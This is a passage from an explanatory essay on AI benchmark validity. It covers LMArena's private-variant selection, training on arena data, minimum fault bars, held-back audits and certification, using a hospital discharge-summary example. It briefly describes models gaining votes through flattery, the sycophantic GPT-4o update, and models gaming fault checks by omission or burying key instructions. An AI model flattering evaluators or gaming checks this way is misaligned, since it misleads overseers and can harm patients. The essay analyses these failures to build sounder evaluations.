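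The correction discounts every vote that length attracts, although some longer answers win because they are more helpful. It also covers only the features someone has listed, so a developer could still gain votes through flattery. Rubric scores need similar corrections. For example, OpenAI reports length-adjusted results on HealthBench Professional, a rubric-based medical benchmark.

### Choosing the version that voters like

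Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private model versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. The site published scores only for publicly available models, so a company could test many versions and release the one that scored best.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates a model's performance, even when the versions are identical. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two copies of one model from Cohere, the AI company where many of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them.

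LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the best score is misleading because of that noise. A margin of 20 points either way implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies of a model would score about 20 points too high on average.

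Singh and colleagues suggest a larger effect, but their figures are inconsistent: they give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that these numbers come from a simulation in which the researchers chose arbitrarily how much the versions differed. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also denies favouring large companies. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

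LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This assumes that voters prefer better answers. New votes correct for luck, but if one of the 27 versions wins because it flatters people, its score will stay high. The sycophantic GPT-4o update similarly did well with the users who tried it before release.

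Training on the site's data has a much larger effect on a related score. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different share of its training data from the site.

| Share of data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

After training for preferences, the model's win rate more than doubled on Arena-Hard, which here used GPT-4o to judge answers to 500 fixed prompts from LMArena's site. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed and showed no gain, so a high score for whole answers is weak evidence of broader ability. The experiment doesn't show that the training made the model worse, and the model may really have become better at answering such prompts. LMArena also points out that no people voted in the experiment,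 so it doesn't establish what would happen on the site itself.

### A minimum bar, then a comparison

Since checklists and preferences miss different things, an evaluator can combine them. Suppose a developer has three versions of a model that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. For each version, the developer counts the drafts with a wrong dose or a missing allergy, and asks doctors to compare whole drafts with those of the current model.

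| Version | Drafts with a serious fault | Preferred to the current model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 52% |
| B | 0.2% | 63% |
| C | 3% | 71% |

Version A has the fewest faults, but doctors find its drafts hardly better than the current ones. Version C does best in the comparison because its drafts read well and the doctors don't check every dose. If the developer first rejects any version with serious faults in more than 0.5% of drafts and then compares the rest, it will choose B.

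Some benchmarks set minimum requirements for each piece of work, as FrontierCode does with its blockers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a legal benchmark that gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, however many criteria it meets. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* instead combines rubric results with language models' comparisons of the analysis and presentation in different submissions to produce one rating. A model can therefore make up for failed checks with better presentation.

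A bar is only as good as its list of faults, and training against it can create new problems. A model could avoid wrong doses by leaving doses out, so the bar has to cover omissions too. Artificial Analysis' methodology includes a test on long medical records that accepts an answer only if at least two of three judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. Showing that a version meets the bar can also take a lot of testing. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 600 drafts without a serious fault to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of drafts have one.

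### A measure kept out of training

Suppose the developer now trains version B to pass the fault checks and win comparisons. The drafts get longer because the doctors who compare them have plenty of time and like thoroughness. Every statement is true, and nothing is missing, but the instruction to repeat a blood test within three days has moved to the second page. The new drafts still pass the fault checks and win the comparisons.

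The developer could detect this with a measure it never uses to train the model or choose between versions. For example, it could give family doctors two minutes with each summary and ask what they need to do next. If the share who mention the blood test falls from 90% to 70%, the summaries now serve their main purpose less well. Training could not exploit this measure directly, so it is more likely to reveal the decline. The panels of stronger graders in the rubric experiments similarly exposed gains that existed only in the training grader's scores.

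Keeping test questions secret, as Artificial Analysis does with 657 tasks on office software, is a weaker precaution because it protects only against leaked answers. In the hospital example, testing on new patients with the same fault checks and unhurried judges would not reveal the buried instruction.

A held-back measure loses its independence if the developer keeps retraining until a version passes. If an unacceptable version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass in ten separate attempts. The developer can limit this by running the audit rarely, or by having an outside organisation run it and report only the final result. But if the audit is secret, outsiders can't check it for mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on private evaluators.

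### Guiding development and certifying a system

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that defenders and critics of benchmarks are often talking about different uses of the same score. A developer checking whether a change helped needs a test that ranks versions correctly, while a hospital deciding whether a system is safe enough needs the absolute score to be meaningful. Education researchers have called these uses *formative* and *summative* evaluation since 1967.

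A test can rank models correctly without accurately measuring how well they perform. Koyejo's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising images. When researchers collected new test images in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A ranking can therefore hold on a harder test of the same kind, though it may not always. Koyejo accepts that training aimed at a benchmark can also make the ranking wrong.

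In the hospital example, suppose version B includes the correct follow-up in 97% of drafts on the developer's test and version A in 94%. On the hospital's own records, which include scanned handwriting, the figures are 88% for B and 84% for A. The developer's test correctly ranked B above A. But if the hospital requires 95%, neither version is ready, and a certifying test on the hospital's own records would show this.

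The consequences of a mistake also differ. A developer who misreads a guiding test may waste a training run, but a hospital that adopts an unsafe system may harm patients. The hospital can reduce the risk with a trial in which doctors check every draft. Regulators often can't try a system first, and companies will optimise for whatever threshold the rules set. Koyejo concludes that nobody yet has a general certificate for open-ended AI systems, although narrow ones exist in fields such as aviation and medical devices.

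Koyejo advises asking what a benchmark is valid for, which means stating the decision it will support, the consequences of an error and the incentives to game it. Bean and colleagues offer a practical way to do this by dividing a benchmark into phenomenon, task, metric and claim. In the two-minute test, the phenomenon is whether a summary helps the next doctor continue the patient's care. The task is to draft summaries from this hospital's records, and the metric is the share of readers who identify the urgent actions. The result could support a claim about adult patients at this hospital, but a children's hospital would need its own evidence. Likewise, a Chatbot Arena score supports a claim about what the site's voters prefer, so a company choosing a model for legal work needs a reason to think its lawyers would vote the same way.

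### The case against relying on experts

Expert judgement may be too slow and expensive to use often, a constraint RAND describes in a comparison of five ways to grade with language models and rubrics. RAND also describes existing language-model judges as biased and inconsistent with expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields, so they can't simply replace experts.

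Experts may also prefer work that looks familiar. Doctors who are used to summaries that begin with the patient's history might mark down one that begins with urgent actions, even if it is safer. Removing the labels doesn't fully solve this. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that GDPval's graders may still have recognised some models, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its own name. The two-minute test would help here too, because it measures what readers learn from a summary instead of whether they like it, so it could identify a good format that the experts had rejected.

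The developer can save expert time by using automatic checks to reject most versions and asking doctors to compare only the last few. If three doctors spend 15 minutes each on a pair of drafts, comparing two versions on 100 patients takes 75 hours. Doing this for 50 versions would take 3,750 hours, compared with 225 for three. Even so, if the doctors reach one verdict per patient, the margin of error on a win rate from 100 patients is about 10 percentage points. The doctors could tell if one version was much better than another, but they would need about 400 patients to detect a 5-point difference, or 300 hours for a single comparison.
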